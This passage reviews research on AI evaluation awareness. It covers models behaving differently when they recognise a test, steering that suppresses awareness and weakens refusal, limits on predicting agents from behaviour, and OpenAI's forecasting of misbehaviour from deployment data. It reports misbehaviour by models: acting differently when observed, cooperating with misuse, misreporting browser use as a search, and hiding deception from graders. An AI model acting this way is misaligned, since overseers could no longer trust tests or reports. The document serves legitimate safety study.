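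The sign appeared far more often when the model was told it was being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers without that instruction and 94% with it. The researchers then tried ten probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted from earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

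The label may mostly record whether the model recognised exam questions, rather than evaluations in general. When nothing stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, but in none of the runs on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. It also appeared in 15% of ordinary chats. The methods' failure is still discouraging, because obvious exam questions should be easier to detect than the subtler cues in a staged safety scenario.

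### What suppression changes besides awareness

A researcher can try to remove the model's awareness of being tested instead of measuring it. Steering attempts this by adding a direction to the network's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. If misbehaviour rises when she steers away from awareness, she may conclude that awareness had been reducing it.

Anthropic has used steering to reduce several models' awareness of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering reduced stated awareness and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. For Claude Opus 4.6, the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic considers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse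 in deployment than its tests suggest. Or suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would work the same way with real users.

A third explanation is that the steering direction may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests, so that subtracting it weakens refusal directly. Feng and colleagues tested this in the open model QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning, then held those neurons at their average value from the other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, fixing 5,000 neurons in this way cut stated awareness of being tested from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell.

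The loss of remarks about a test was not the main reason refusals fell. On questions where the reasoning mentioned no test with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

To isolate the direct effect on refusal, the researchers ran a second version of the intervention. Let Δ be the change that it makes to a layer's output, and r the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The second version applies only

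Δ − (Δ · r) r,

which leaves the layer's output along r as it was. If the first coordinate is refusal and the intervention would change the output by (−2, −3), the second version changes it by (0, −3). Stated awareness stayed low, but some of the refusals returned. The comparison let the researchers divide the original fall in refusals into three parts.

| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
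|---|---|
| Missing remarks about being tested | 4–10% |
| Direct effect along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit, and its interval includes zero. The last share is an upper limit on the role of unstated awareness. About half of the apparent effect of awareness was therefore a side effect of the intervention, and that proportion could be larger because one direction may not capture everything that controls refusal. These figures come from a single model, but weaker refusal would also produce cooperation with misuse, the behaviour that increased in Opus 4.6.

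Suppression may not remove unstated awareness either. Feng and colleagues found that their intervention lowered a probe's score by 1.98 before the model started reasoning, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop was not specific to awareness.

The effects of steering vary between studies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering towards "evaluation" made a model with about 8 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" made it safer, with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no effect in that study, but Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in which unrelated control directions could match the effect of those designed to suppress awareness.

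Compliance also varied with the kind of test the model described. Zhuang and Aranguri separated remarks about a test of abilities, such as following instructions, from remarks about a test of limits. Qwen3-32B complied with the harmful request 57% of the time when it made the first kind of remark and 25% when it made the second. Steering the model away from awareness of being tested narrowed this 32-point gap to 24 points, and steering towards it widened the gap to 46. Steering also changed how common each kind of remark was, so two interventions that remove the same share of remarks could leave very different behaviour.

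Donnelly and colleagues then inserted such remarks into reasoning that had contained none. Ten of eleven remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction, though the signs in the paper's results paragraph are the opposite of those in its abstract and discussion, probably because the figures in that paragraph are changes in refusal mislabelled as compliance. Removing remarks worked less well, because the same kind of remark reappeared in 66% of the model's new continuations. A study that deletes a remark only once may therefore underestimate its effect. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers, so the anti-scheming result may not hold for every model.

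### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

The move from test to deployment can also be treated as a general problem of predicting an agent in an environment where nobody has observed it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive exact limits on such predictions from three assumptions:

- The agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility in that model.
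- The agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where people have observed it.
- The observer knows those effects too, and can see the utility that the agent maximises.

They bound the preference gap, which is the expected utility of one action minus that of another, according to the agent's own model of the new environment. If the lower bound is above zero, the observer can be sure the agent will not choose the second action.

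Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, also called 0 and 1. The agent has learned these outcomes correctly:

| Patients | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure naturally at 1 (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Blood pressure naturally at 0 (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone | 40% | 60% |

The agent prefers treatment 1. It now has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had that level anyway. They contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the success rate of treatment 0, and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to that of treatment 1. Nobody has seen the other 60% at level 1, so their success rate under each treatment could be anything from 0 to 1 in the agent's model. The agent could therefore expect an overall success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 for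 treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1. The advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match the table exactly. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%, so treatment 0 is the better choice.

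The prediction improves if the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of patients naturally had level 1, with the same success rates at that level. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. With these success rates, the observer can do so whenever more than two thirds of patients naturally have level 1.

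Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in one version of the example. If the agent maximises a related measure of health instead of the recorded one, it falls to −0.64. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Observations from several environments can narrow the bounds.

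The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a model believes 5% of a test's scenarios are real and never acts covertly in those. If it believed all of them were real, its rate of covert actions could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, because nobody has observed how it acts in the other 95% when it believes they are real. To narrow the range, a researcher has to make more of the scenarios convincing, or assume that the ones the model recognises as tests resemble the ones it doesn't. She also has to know which scenarios the model believed were real.

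### Deployment data as the truth

Once a company releases a model, it can compare its predictions of the model's behaviour with what the model does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model.

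The real prompts largely avoided the problem of recognition. On all three measures, the rate of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, whereas the alignment tests produced far higher rates.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For the categories of banned content that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

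The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

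Agents that edit files and use other software are harder to simulate. To simulate internal coding work at OpenAI, researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave that model the original records and a copy of the code, a judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart.

Deployment data have gaps of their own:

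- Rare failures: a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
- Missing traffic: the ChatGPT data left out business accounts, programmatic access, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.
- Changing use: people may give a more capable model tasks and tools that do not appear in old conversations.
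- Single replies: like replay in the usage logs, the simulation may miss how users adapt to the new model, because it generates only the next message.

The grader is a more basic problem because it produces both the forecast and the rate used to check it. If it misses nine out of ten deceptive replies in both simulation and real use, the two measured rates will still match, although the real rate of deception is ten times the measured rate. Williams and colleagues note that detecting strategic deception often depends on signs of intent in the model's reasoning, and that future models' reasoning may show fewer of them. A model that hides its deception from the grader would lower both measured rates. Investigators could detect this error by taking a sample of conversations and checking the model's claims against independent records, such as the files it changed or the searches it ran.
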